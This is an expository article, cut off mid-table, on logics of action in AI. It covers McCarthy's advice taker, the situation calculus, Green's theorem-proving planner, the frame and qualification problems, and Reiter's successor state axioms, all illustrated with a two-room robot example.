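# Logics of action in artificial intelligence: planning, the frame and ramification problems, and machine learning

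## What is a logic of action for?

A logic of action is a formal language for describing what each action requires, what it changes and what it leaves unchanged. With such a description and some facts about the present, a program can infer what a course of action would lead to, and so choose one that reaches a goal. The subject spans artificial intelligence and philosophical logic. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, set out the basic proposal in 1958, and much of the early work took place at Stanford University and the nearby Stanford Research Institute. Automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions for robots and other machines, developed largely around logics of action.

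### The trip to the airport

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), presented at a conference in Teddington, England, proposed a program called the advice taker, which nobody had yet written. McCarthy observed that people instruct computers mainly with commands, but instruct each other mainly by describing the situation and adding a few words about what they want. A machine carries out commands faster, but descriptions have logical consequences, their order matters much less, and the speaker needs to know little about the recipient's inner state. The advice taker was to store descriptions as logical sentences, draw conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusion that had the form of a command. McCarthy proposed to credit a program with common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew.

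In the deliberately mundane worked example, a traveller is sitting at a desk at home, where the car also is, and wants to be at the airport. The first premises are at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county) and at(airport, county), where "I" is the traveller. Another rule makes "at" transitive, so anything at the desk is also at home and in the county. The next premises cover movement. Home is walkable and the county is drivable. The traveller can walk between any two spots in a walkable place, and can drive between any two spots in a drivable place if the traveller and the car are both at the starting point. Going to a place results in being there. The premise want(at(I, airport)) sets the goal.

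The remaining premises could be used for almost any problem. If a condition x makes an action y possible, and doing y brings about z, then y can achieve z starting from x. These steps can be chained. If y leads from x to z and u leads from z to v, then doing y and then u leads from x to v. The last premise connects reasoning to behaviour. If x holds now, and a sequence of actions beginning with y leads from x to something wanted, then do(y).

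The advice taker derives from these premises that the traveller can walk from the desk to the car, that a traveller at the car can drive from home to the airport, and that the two steps together lead from the desk to the airport. The derivation ends with do(go(desk, car, walking)), and the machine then carries out this first step of the trip.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the meeting that all this belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In *Discussion of the Paper*, he pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper and that the premises never mention the time, and he asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would find the few that matter. McCarthy replied that the logic was meant to be faultless even though nobody could guarantee the premises, and that the intended conclusion was the instruction to walk to the car, not that the traveller is at the airport. This answers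 the charge of bad logic but doesn't really answer the objection about the taxi. The last premise lets a machine derive the first step of any plan that works, so a machine that also had facts about taxis would derive two instructions and have no basis for choosing between them.

Another gap, which matters more for what came later, is that the formulas don't specify when they are true. Once the traveller has walked to the car, at(I, desk) is false, but it remains in memory alongside at(I, car). The plan also depends on the car still being at home when the traveller reaches it. The derivation doesn't have to prove this, because it treats at(car, home) as true with no time attached.

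### States, fluents and actions

A logic of action describes the world at particular moments. A state is a description of the world, or of the part that matters, at one moment. A fluent is a fact or quantity whose value can change over time, such as whether a lamp is on. An action leads from one state to another. Its preconditions are what must hold for the action to be possible, and its effects are the fluents it makes true or false. McCarthy's later formalism for this, the situation calculus, also names each point that a course of action can lead to.

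Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, express the same idea mathematically. An action maps each state to the set of states that might result. If the set is empty, nobody can perform the action in that state. If it has one member, the action is deterministic there, and if it has several, the outcome is uncertain. Which case applies depends partly on who describes the action. Turning off a computer is uncertain for a user who has seen it stay on for no apparent reason, but deterministic for an expert who can predict when that will happen.

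One small example can illustrate most of the formal tools in this field. A robot works in two rooms, A and B, with a parcel and a lamp. Six fluents describe the state: RobotAt(A), RobotAt(B), ParcelAt(A), ParcelAt(B), Holding (the robot is holding the parcel) and LampOn. At the start, the robot and the parcel are in A, the lamp is off and the robot is holding nothing. There are five actions.

| Action | Precondition | Effects |
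|---|---|---|
| Go(A, B) | RobotAt(A) | RobotAt(B) becomes true and RobotAt(A) false; if Holding is true, ParcelAt(B) becomes true and ParcelAt(A) false |
| Go(B, A) | RobotAt(B) | The same, with A and B exchanged |
| PickUp | Robot and parcel are in the same room, and Holding is false | Holding becomes true |
| Drop | Holding | Holding becomes false |
| Toggle | None; the robot can work the lamp from either room | LampOn switches to its opposite value |

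Toggle has what Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call a conditional effect, since its result depends on the state before the action. The two Go actions also have conditional effects, because a parcel moves with the robot only if the robot is holding it.

Six fluents that are each true or false allow 64 combinations, but only 12 are possible states. The robot and the parcel are each in exactly one room, and the robot can hold the parcel only if both are in the same room.

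### Four jobs for one description

The table contains no instructions for the robot, so the same few lines can serve several purposes.

Prediction means working out what will be true after given actions are performed in a given state. For example, after PickUp and Go(A, B), the parcel is in B and the lamp is still off. Planning means finding actions that achieve a given goal. If the goal is to have the parcel in B with the lamp on, one plan is PickUp, Go(A, B), Toggle. In the standard form of the problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) traces to work by Herbert Simon in the 1960s, the program knows the starting state and looks for a series of feasible actions that turn it into the desired one.

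Checking a plan is easier than finding one, and it is useful on its own because it can catch errors that are easy to miss at a glance. For example, the sequence Go(A, B), PickUp fails at the second step because the robot is by then in B, while the parcel is still in A.

Explanation means working out what happened from an observation. Suppose someone later finds the robot in A, the parcel in B and the lamp off. The shortest story is PickUp, Go(A, B), Drop, Go(B, A). A story in which the robot also toggled the lamp twice fits just as well, and the description of the actions gives no reason to reject it. Shanahan argued in *Prediction Is Deduction but Explanation Is Abduction* that the same laws can serve for both prediction and explanation, provided that the inference differs. Prediction uses deduction to find what must follow, while explanation uses abduction to look for events that would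 account for the observation if they had occurred.

### What follows from what

All four jobs depend on a notion of one thing following from others, and the usual choice is classical first-order logic. Its formulas use names for objects (desk, car) and predicates for properties and relations (at). They combine these with connectives for "not", "and", "or" and "if", and with quantifiers for "every" and "some". The transitivity rule in the airport example is a first-order formula:

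∀x ∀y ∀z (at(x, y) ∧ at(y, z) → at(x, z))

In words, for every x, y and z, if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the standard account of what such formulas mean. An interpretation specifies a collection of objects, the object each name stands for, and the objects each predicate is true of. A model of a set of formulas is an interpretation that makes all of them true. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every model of the premises. For example, the premises that the parcel is in A or B and that it is not in A entail ParcelAt(B), because the parcel is in B in every model of those premises.

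Entailment is therefore monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. A new premise can rule out some models, but it can't bring back any that the earlier premises excluded, so whatever was true in all the old models is true in all those that remain. This is the right behavior for mathematics, where proving a new theorem shouldn't invalidate an old one.

In everyday reasoning, new information can make us withdraw a conclusion. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, imagine a Professor Jones who always has an espresso in the campus café after lunch. It is one o'clock, so you conclude that she is there and set off to find her. Then you meet a crowd leaving the building because of a fire alarm, and you drop that conclusion, although nothing you believed about her habits was false.

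### Knowing enough and thinking fast enough

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) divided intelligence into two parts, and a reasoning program can fail in either. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. To isolate the epistemological part, they described a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", which never looks for a plan or a proof. A person supplies the proof step by step, and the program checks it and acts once the proof establishes that it should.

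McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, turned the division into a test. In this test, a robot stores its observations in memory as sentences and acts whenever it deduces that it should. The theory is epistemologically inadequate if no program, however fast, could reach the goal by the deductions the theory allows. It is heuristically inadequate if some program could, but none at a reasonable speed. For example, if the robot's description omits the fact that a held parcel moves with it, no amount of computing will produce a proof that the parcel can get to B. If the description includes that fact but the building is enlarged until a hundred fluents can each be true or false, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so a proof may well exist but be hard to find.

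Most of this field's early theory concerns the epistemological part. McCarthy distinguished using logic to study a problem from using logical sentences inside a program, so this theory can be useful to people who build machines even if the finished machine will not prove theorems. Acting on stored sentences is slow, and a large system would need to compile much of its information into faster forms. A ball player watches the ball out of built-in habit, but also knows the rule as a sentence and can pass it on as advice.

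Others gave logic a smaller role, or none. Allen Newell, another of AI's founders, thought it was a tool for analysing knowledge, not something for intelligent agents to reason with. Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, agreed with the first claim but used a puzzle to dispute the second. Three blocks stand in a row. The left one is green, the right one is blue, and the middle one's colour is unknown. Is there a green block next to a block that isn't green? There is, because if the middle block is green, it is next to the blue one, and if it isn't, the green left block is next to it. Reaching this answer requires reasoning by cases about something unknown, and Moore knew of no AI system that could do this unless it was explicitly based on formal logic.

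That last observation is out of date, since language models now handle such puzzles without anyone writing formulas for them. Their success counts against the strongest version of McCarthy's position, that nobody can build the reasoning without first having a logical account of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports as controversial. A weaker version is much harder to refute. It holds that the table of actions determines whether a plan works in the two rooms, regardless of whether the plan came from a theorem prover, a lookup table or a neural network. The table may leave out something about the real rooms, such as a dead bulb in the lamp, and then a plan can pass every check and still leave the room dark.

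### Where the trouble starts

Even tiny worlds are hard to describe adequately. McCarthy and Hayes found one difficulty while formalising a telephone call, in which the caller looks up a number, dials it and gets into conversation, provided that the caller has a telephone and the other person is at home. Their premises included both conditions at the start, but the proof failed because nothing guaranteed that the conditions would still hold after the caller had looked up the number. They amended the look-up rule by hand and admitted that the fix was ad hoc. With n actions and m fluents, they noted, one might need mn such conditions. The robot has five actions and six fluents, which makes 30 pairs, and in 19 of them the action never affects the fluent. For instance, Go(A, B) does not affect the lamp. A person reading the table takes that for granted, but a first-order theory containing only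 the listed effects does not entail it. The frame problem is the problem of representing what an action does not change without listing every case.

Indirect effects cause the opposite problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who walks into a room also moves the shirt they are wearing, but nobody would list the shirt's movement among the effects of walking. The robot's table lists the parcel's movement under both Go actions, which is manageable for one parcel. But if the parcel contains a letter with a stamp on it, every action that moves the robot needs a longer entry. The ramification problem is how to derive such indirect effects without listing them for every action.

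Actions can also fail because of obstacles nobody thought of. McCarthy and Hayes listed ways for the telephone call to fail, such as a torn-out page, an inked-over number, a fault on the line, or a sudden illness at the other end, and they could have extended the list indefinitely. This is the qualification problem, and it is hard to handle in a monotonic logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose the description contains the rule that PickUp results in Holding whenever its precondition is met. If we then add that someone has glued the parcel to the floor and that the robot cannot come to hold a glued parcel, the theory entails both that the robot holds the parcel after PickUp and that it doesn't. McCarthy gave the similar example of a rowing boat, which may have a leak or no oars. We want to say that the boat will get people across the river unless something prevents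 it, but the program then still needs a way to conclude, or at least conjecture, that nothing does.

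## How does the situation calculus turn planning into proof?

The premises for the airport trip did not represent time, so at(I, desk) stayed in memory as true after the traveller had left the desk. In the situation calculus, every fact that can change has an extra argument naming the situation it is about. The robot can then be in A in situation s and in B in situation s′ without contradiction. The claim that some course of action reaches the goal also becomes an ordinary logical formula, which a theorem prover can try to derive from a description of the actions.

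### Situations, actions and fluents as objects

McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one in full, so a program has some facts about a situation and deduces others. They defined a fluent as a function of situations. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The expression result(p, σ, s) names the situation that results when person p carries out σ, starting in s. Their axiom for opening a safe, written here with x for the safe, shows how the pieces fit together:

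at(p, x, s) ∧ has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, x) → open(x, result(p, opens(x, k), s))

In words, if p is at the safe and has a key k that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with k. The action opens(x, k) is a term, an expression that names an object, like "desk" and "car" in the airport example. Since actions and situations are objects, quantifiers can range over them.

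Fluents can be objects too. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holds(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s, so Holds(LampOn, s) replaces LampOn(s). The Edinburgh lecture notes *The Situation Calculus and the Frame Problem* treat the two styles as equivalent. The Holds style is wordier, but it lets a single formula cover all fluents.

The σ in result(p, σ, s) can be a single action or a strategy, written like a computer program with tests and loops. One of McCarthy and Hayes's strategies is to walk 17 blocks south, turn right and keep walking until a sign reads "Chestnut Street". They showed how to turn such a program into a first-order sentence whose proof establishes that the walk ends and gets John home. Somebody still has to think of the strategy, since the proof only confirms that it works.

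They also admitted a weakness in result(p, σ, s). It assumes that an action leads to one definite situation even if nobody will ever perform it. For example, if you ask people how they would feel after challenging someone to a duel, they might reply that it depends on what had driven them to it.

Later versions define a situation as a history of actions. A term then always identifies one situation, though it may be hard to tell what is true there. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) uses S0 for the initial situation, before any action, and do(a, s) for the situation reached from s by doing a. If the robot starts in S0 and toggles the lamp twice, it ends up in do(Toggle, do(Toggle, S0)). All six fluents have the same values there as in S0, but it is a different situation because it has a different history. So the robot has 12 possible states but infinitely many situations,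 which form a tree with S0 at the root and five branches from each situation.

Many of these branches are histories that could never happen. Of the five situations one step from S0, only three are executable, because a robot in A can't set out from B and can't drop a parcel it isn't holding. The formula Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s.

### Axioms for the robot

With this notation, the robot's table of actions becomes a set of formulas. The variable s stands for any situation. There is one precondition axiom for each action:

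- Poss(Go(A, B), s) ↔ Holds(RobotAt(A), s)
- Poss(Go(B, A), s) ↔ Holds(RobotAt(B), s)
- Poss(PickUp, s) ↔ ¬Holds(Holding, s) ∧ ∃x (Holds(RobotAt(x), s) ∧ Holds(ParcelAt(x), s))
- Poss(Drop, s) ↔ Holds(Holding, s)
- Poss(Toggle, s)

The double arrows are a deliberate simplification. We can safely claim that the robot can drop the parcel *only if* it is holding it, but a program could never infer from that alone that dropping is possible. The double arrow adds that holding the parcel is *enough*, which ignores jammed grippers and everything else that might go wrong. Soutchanski explicitly makes the same choice, ignoring "minor" qualifications and assuming that the axioms list every precondition. This makes the proofs possible but leaves the qualification problem unsolved.

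The effect axioms give what each action makes true or false.

| Effect axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Poss(Go(A, B), s) → Holds(RobotAt(B), do(Go(A, B), s)) | After going from A to B, the robot is in B |
| Poss(Go(A, B), s) → ¬Holds(RobotAt(A), do(Go(A, B), s)) | It is no longer in A |
| Poss(Go(A, B), s) ∧ Holds(Holding, s) → Holds(ParcelAt(B), do(Go(A, B), s)) | If it was holding the parcel, the parcel is in B |
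| Poss(Go(A, B), s) ∧ Holds(Holding, s) → ¬Holds(ParcelAt(A), do(Go(A, B), s)) | If it was holding the parcel, the parcel is no longer in A |
| Poss(PickUp, s) → Holds(Holding, do(PickUp, s)) | After picking up, the robot is holding the parcel |
| Poss(Drop, s) → ¬Holds(Holding, do(Drop, s)) | After dropping, it isn't |
| ¬Holds(LampOn, s) → Holds(LampOn, do(Toggle, s)) | Toggling turns the lamp on if it was off |
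| Holds(LampOn, s) → ¬Holds(LampOn, do(Toggle, s)) | Toggling turns the lamp off if it was on |

Go(B, A) needs four more axioms like the first four, for a total of 12. Finally, the proof needs a description of S0, in which the robot and the parcel are in A and nowhere else, the lamp is off and the robot is holding nothing.

### Reading a plan off a proof

In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green (1969) used a theorem prover, QA3, to find a plan as well as justify it. QA3 ran at the Stanford Research Institute, where it also served as an experimental problem solver for the institute's robot. Green expressed the planning problem as the question of whether there exists a state in which the goal is true. A proof that answers this by constructing a term for such a state also provides the plan, because the term lists the actions that lead there.

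QA3 used resolution, a method from the 1960s for proof by contradiction. The program rewrites the premises and the negation of the conjecture as clauses, which are formulas such as "A or B or not C". It then looks for two clauses that contain the same formula, negated in only one of them, and combines them into a new clause without that formula. Often the two formulas match only after the program substitutes terms for variables, a step called unification. If the program derives a contradiction, the conjecture follows from the premises.

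Green's addition was the answer literal, a tag that travels with the denied goal and records the substitutions. In the simplest example, an object is at point b in state s1, and a robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. The first clause amounts to "either the object is not at d in state s, or s is an answer". Merging this with the axiom for the second push replaces s with push(object1, c, d, s), and the object now has to be at c beforehand. The axiom for the first push takes care of that, and the known starting position completes the proof. The tag then contains

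push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s1))

The innermost action is performed first, so the plan is to push from b to c and then from c to d. The prover found the last action first, but this order depends on the search strategy. Green proved that the answers are correct whatever strategy the prover uses.

A proof that a suitable state exists doesn't always provide a usable plan. In another of Green's examples, action i takes a machine from a to either b or c, and nobody knows which. Action j leads from b to the goal, and action k leads there from c. The prover establishes that the goal is reachable and answers "i then j, or i then k". This is true, but it doesn't specify which action should follow i. Green therefore added axioms for a test and a conditional operation, so that the prover could construct "do i, then j if you are at b, otherwise k".

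### Where the robot's proof stops

Now suppose the robot's goal is to be in B holding the parcel. The conjecture for the theorem prover is

∃s (Holds(RobotAt(B), s) ∧ Holds(Holding, s))

The obvious plan is PickUp, Go(A, B). Working backwards, the prover can use the axiom for Go(A, B) to get the robot into B, so the goal situation has the form do(Go(A, B), s₁), where the robot is in A in s₁. It must also show that the robot is holding the parcel in do(Go(A, B), s₁). It can't, because the only effect axiom that makes Holding true is about the situation immediately after PickUp, and this situation comes immediately after Go(A, B).

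A better theorem prover wouldn't help, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the axioms. The axioms have a model in which the robot loses its grip whenever it does anything other than PickUp, and every PickUp leaves the robot in A. This behaviour is absurd, but it violates none of the formulas above. In that model the robot is never both in B and holding the parcel, so the axioms don't entail that any plan will achieve this. In McCarthy's terms, the description is epistemologically inadequate.

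Two further premises repair the proof:

- Poss(Go(A, B), s) ∧ Holds(Holding, s) → Holds(Holding, do(Go(A, B), s))
- Poss(PickUp, s) ∧ Holds(RobotAt(A), s) → Holds(RobotAt(A), do(PickUp, s))

These are frame axioms, formulas stating that an action leaves a fluent unchanged. The first ensures that the robot keeps its grip while moving from A to B. The second, which is easier to overlook, ensures that the robot is still in A after picking up the parcel. It must be there to set out from A, and no effect axiom guarantees that it is. With both axioms, the proof runs as follows.

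| Premise used | What remains to prove | Situation constructed so far |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | The robot is in B and holding the parcel in s | s |
| Effect of Go(A, B) | It is in A in s₁; it is holding the parcel in do(Go(A, B), s₁) | do(Go(A, B), s₁) |
| First frame axiom | It is in A and holding the parcel in s₁ | do(Go(A, B), s₁) |
| Effect of PickUp | It is in A in do(PickUp, s₂); PickUp is possible in s₂ | do(Go(A, B), do(PickUp, s₂)) |
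| Second frame axiom | It is in A in s₂; PickUp is possible in s₂ | do(Go(A, B), do(PickUp, s₂)) |
| Facts about S0 | Nothing | do(Go(A, B), do(PickUp, S0)) |

Read from the inside out, the last term is the plan.

Green's pushing example needed no such premises because each push depends only on the object's position, which the previous push establishes. Longer problems generally do need them. In the puzzle of a monkey that must move a box and climb on it to reach some bananas, Green's axiom for climbing includes a clause that keeps the box where it is. Without that clause, the axioms would not guarantee that the box is still under the bananas once the monkey is on top of it.

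### The frame problem as McCarthy and Hayes met it

McCarthy and Hayes's telephone proof failed for the same reason as the robot's. Their premises about where q is and what p has applied to situation s0, but p dials in the situation result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s0). They made an ad hoc repair by adding what were in effect two frame axioms to the axiom for looking up a number. With this addition, if q is at some place and p has some object before the look-up, both are still true afterwards. A longer sequence of actions would need many more such additions, and they named this difficulty the frame problem. Philosophers later applied the name to a wider problem about relevance.

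The word "frame" comes from the first solution they suggested. A programmer who writes location(p) := y changes one variable and doesn't have to say that the others keep their values. McCarthy and Hayes proposed to attach a number of fluents to a "frame" in a similar way and describe each action by the fluents it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". This works in a computer because a memory cell physically keeps its contents until something overwrites them. A set of formulas has no such default, because formulas only rule out models, and whatever they don't rule out remains possible.

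The robot's actions and fluents form 30 action-fluent pairs. In 19 of them, the action never affects the fluent. In 7 others, the action changes the fluent directly. Each Go action changes both RobotAt fluents, PickUp and Drop change Holding, and Toggle changes LampOn. In the remaining 4, a Go action moves the parcel indirectly if the robot is holding it. The 19 unaffected pairs need frame axioms, and so do the 4 indirect ones, because the parcel stays where it is if the robot isn't holding it. Each of these 23 pairs needs one axiom for a fluent that stays true and another for a fluent that stays false, so there are 46 frame axioms in addition to the 12 effect axioms. Soutchanski puts the worst case at about twice the number of actions times the number of fluents, which would be 60 here.

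The proportion of non-effects gets worse as the description grows. Suppose the rooms have a hundred lamps, each with its own switch. There are then 104 actions and 105 fluents, making 10,920 action-fluent pairs. The action can change the fluent in 110 of these and never does in the other 10,810. In general, if each of n actions affects only a few of m fluents, the number of effects grows roughly in proportion to n, while the number of non-effects grows almost as fast as mn.

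Quantifiers can shorten the list if the objects are alike. One pair of formulas can state that toggling a lamp leaves every other lamp as it was. Green did the same for the Stanford robot with a single axiom stating that pushing an object doesn't move any other object. But this only helps within one kind of action and one kind of fluent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, painting an object doesn't change its position and moving it doesn't change its colour, and each fact needs its own axiom. If the description also covers weight and temperature, painting and moving each need axioms for those as well.

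### Correct, but a poor way to write things down

Frame axioms solve the problem in one sense. They are true of the world the author has in mind, need nothing beyond classical logic, and, if there are enough of them, yield every expected conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as a solution to the purely logical problem and reports that people have used them successfully in quite complex formalisations. McCarthy (1986), in *The Frame Problem Today*, also acknowledged that one can write them out when there are only a few actions and properties.

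*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) divides the frame problem into two parts. The representational frame problem is the effort of specifying everything that actions don't change. The inferential frame problem is the effort of computing, from those specifications, what is still true later.

Frame axioms cause problems beyond their number. An author who forgets one gets no warning and cannot complete any proof that depends on it. The description is also hard to extend. Someone who adds a radio to the robot's rooms cannot just state what switches it on and off. They must also state that each existing action does not affect the radio, and that using the radio does not affect the robot, the parcel or the lamp.

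Additions can also make an old frame axiom false. Green noticed that the axiom about pushing fails if the pushed object bumps into another one and moves it. As with the parcel glued to the floor, adding the new fact makes the theory contradict itself. Someone has to find the frame axiom and rewrite it with an exception, then do the same for the next exception. People seem to manage with a much shorter rule, roughly that things stay as they are unless something changes them, but no finite list of frame axioms for particular actions amounts to that rule.

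### The cost of carrying facts forward

Even if a theorem prover were given all the frame axioms, it would still have to use them. Thielscher illustrates this with a murder story. A nephew pours milk into a cup of tea, and his aunt drinks it and dies of poison. He had no chance to poison the tea beforehand, so the poison must have been in the milk. Drinking poison kills only someone who is alive, so in a formal version of the story the prover has to show that the aunt was still alive after he added the milk. That requires a frame axiom stating that people survive the mixing of substances.

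One such step takes little computation. But suppose the robot turns on the lamp, picks up the parcel, takes it to B, drops it and returns to A. To show that the lamp is still on at the end, the prover has to derive LampOn again after each of the last four actions, using a separate frame axiom each time. Any other fact that matters at the end must be derived in a similar way, so the work grows with both the length of the plan and the number of facts. The prover also has to do this work for plans that fail, and it usually tries many of those before it finds one that succeeds.

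Frame axioms also enlarge the search. To find a situation in which the robot is holding the parcel, a prover can use the effect of PickUp. But a frame axiom states that Toggle leaves Holding unchanged, so the prover can also try do(Toggle, s₁) and look for an s₁ in which the robot is already holding the parcel. It can then try another Toggle to reach s₁, and so on forever. These steps are all valid, but they bring the plan no closer to completion.

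Green warned in 1969 that a prover would take a long time if it had to establish many conditions at every state of a conjectured solution. The choice of axioms also made a great difference. Several people wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and many of their versions led to no solution. With one good set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc puzzle easily, accepting only 25 of the 98 clauses it generated. Green expected four discs to be much harder.

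Successor state axioms give the exact conditions for a fluent to hold after any action, so no one has to write separate frame axioms. Thielscher points out, however, that a prover still has to work out whether each fact holds in every intermediate situation. STRIPS, the planner that the same institute developed for its robot, avoided most of that work by storing a list of facts and changing only those that an action affects.

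Soutchanski and Young (2023), in *Planning as Theorem Proving with Heuristics*, describe planning by proof in the situation calculus as a project abandoned as impossible 50 years earlier. They built such a planner, with a heuristic to guide its search. It was slower than standard planners, but it found shorter plans and explored fewer states. Deduction can therefore produce good plans if a heuristic steers it away from useless steps, although each step still takes more computation than in a planner that simply updates a list.

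## Can ordinary logic say compactly what does not change?

The robot needs 46 frame axioms because each one covers a single action and a single fluent. Many of them follow from a few facts about causes. For example, only Drop can end the robot's hold on the parcel, so a robot holding the parcel still holds it after Toggle or either Go action. A formula of classical logic that states what can cause a change can therefore replace a group of frame axioms.

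### Listing what could have caused a change

Andrew Haas proposed formulas of this kind in 1987. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed the idea and named it explanation closure. An explanation closure axiom lists every action that could have produced a given change. Two of them cover the robot's grip (in the shorter notation, where Holding(s) replaces Holds(Holding, s)):

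- Holding(s) ∧ ¬Holding(do(a, s)) → a = Drop
- ¬Holding(s) ∧ Holding(do(a, s)) → a = PickUp

In words, if the robot was holding the parcel before action a but not after it, then a was Drop. If it was holding the parcel after a but not before, then a was PickUp. The variable a ranges over all actions.

Suppose the robot is holding the parcel and goes from A to B. If it had lost the parcel on the way, the first axiom would imply that Go(A, B) is the same action as Drop. These are obviously different actions, but first-order logic allows two names to stand for one object, so we have to add the premise Go(A, B) ≠ Drop, which is called a unique names axiom. It then follows that the robot is still holding the parcel in B.

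Schubert argued that such a description stays short because only a few actions change any given fluent, while each action leaves many fluents unchanged. The closure axioms should then be about as long in total as the effect axioms. He conceded that nobody could make this claim fully precise, since it is about what natural descriptions of the world look like.

Closure axioms can also be true where frame axioms are false. Schubert imagined a man walking across a room while a robot carries a box with a cat in it. The frame axiom that walking leaves colours unchanged is unreliable here, because someone else might paint the doormat during the walk. The closure axiom that an object changes colour only if someone paints or dyes it is safer. If the man only walked and the robot only lifted and carried the box, the cat and the doormat have kept their colours. This inference depends on knowing everything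 the man and the robot did, and on nobody else being able to interfere. Schubert thought the method might reach its limit there, because it lacks a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents.

### Deriving the successor state axiom

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, combined the effect axioms and closure axioms for each fluent into a single formula. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, set out the derivation. It begins by collecting everything that can make a fluent F true into one condition, γ⁺(a, s), and everything that can make it false into another, γ⁻(a, s). For ParcelAt(B), these are:

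- γ⁺: a = Go(A, B) ∧ Holding(s)
- γ⁻: a = Go(B, A) ∧ Holding(s)

The effect axioms for F then take the form

1. γ⁺(a, s) → F(do(a, s))
2. γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s))

These leave open whether F could also change for some other reason. The next step is to assume that it can't, which gives two closure axioms:

3. ¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ⁺(a, s)
4. F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ⁻(a, s)

Now suppose F is true after action a. If it was false before, γ⁺ must hold, by formula 3. If it was true before, γ⁻ must be false, or formula 2 would have made F false. In the other direction, γ⁺ makes F true by formula 1, and if F was already true and γ⁻ is false, formula 4 ensures that F stays true. Putting the two directions together gives the successor state axiom:

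F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

A fluent holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

This solution assumes that the effect axioms are complete, that actions with different names are different, and that no action makes the same fluent both true and false in the same situation. Without the third assumption, γ⁺ and γ⁻ could hold together, and formulas 1 and 2 would then contradict each other. Toggle satisfies this assumption because it turns the lamp on only if it was off, and off only if it was on.

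The robot's six successor state axioms are as follows.

| Fluent | It holds in do(a, s) if and only if |
|---|---|
| RobotAt(A) | a = Go(B, A) ∨ (RobotAt(A, s) ∧ a ≠ Go(A, B)) |
| RobotAt(B) | a = Go(A, B) ∨ (RobotAt(B, s) ∧ a ≠ Go(B, A)) |
| ParcelAt(A) | (a = Go(B, A) ∧ Holding(s)) ∨ (ParcelAt(A, s) ∧ ¬(a = Go(A, B) ∧ Holding(s))) |
| ParcelAt(B) | (a = Go(A, B) ∧ Holding(s)) ∨ (ParcelAt(B, s) ∧ ¬(a = Go(B, A) ∧ Holding(s))) |
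| Holding | a = PickUp ∨ (Holding(s) ∧ a ≠ Drop) |
| LampOn | (a = Toggle ∧ ¬LampOn(s)) ∨ (LampOn(s) ∧ a ≠ Toggle) |

The table, like many later versions of the successor state axioms, leaves out the condition Poss(a, s), which says that action a is possible in situation s. *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, by Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, puts this condition in front of each axiom because the effect axioms apply only to possible actions. Without it, the axioms also describe the results of impossible actions, which Reiter called ghost situations, as Vaezian notes in *On the Role of Possibility in Action Execution and Knowledge* (2019). These situations do no harm as long as someone separately checks that each action in a plan is possible.

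### How much shorter is it?

Six successor state axioms replace the robot's 12 effect axioms and 46 frame axioms. The 5 precondition axioms remain, and the unique names axioms add 10 inequalities, one for each pair of actions, though a program can apply these just by comparing names. With a hundred lamps, 105 successor state axioms replace 21,628 frame axioms. Longer formulas don't cancel this saving because, as Brachman and Levesque point out, the length of each axiom is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent.

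The description is also easier to extend. Adding a radio to the rooms requires one successor state axiom for the radio and a precondition axiom for each new action. The axiom for Holding can stay as it is. Once the unique names axioms distinguish using the radio's switch from PickUp and Drop, the Holding axiom implies that using the switch does not change what is held.

A basic action theory consists of the successor state, precondition and unique names axioms, a description of S0, and a few general axioms about situations. The format is still in use, for example in *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), which applies it to obligations in legal contracts.

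### Regression: moving a question back to the start

The left side of a successor state axiom describes the situation after an action, and the right side refers only to the situation before the action. Replacing the left side with the right turns a question about the later situation into an equivalent question about the earlier one. Regression repeats this replacement until the question is only about S0. Poss can be replaced in the same way using precondition axioms.

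Reiter proved that, for any definite sequence of actions, the whole theory entails a formula about the final situation exactly when the description of S0 and the unique names axioms entail the regressed formula. The remaining proof is only about S0, so it involves no change. Vaezian explains that regression loses no information because each step replaces a formula with an equivalent one.

Suppose the robot's goal is to be in B holding the parcel, and its plan is to pick up the parcel and then go to B. Let S1 be do(PickUp, S0) and S2 be do(Go(A, B), S1). For the plan to work, the goal must hold in S2, and each action must be possible when the robot performs it.

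| Question | Replacement | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| RobotAt(B, S2) | Go(A, B) = Go(A, B) ∨ … | True |
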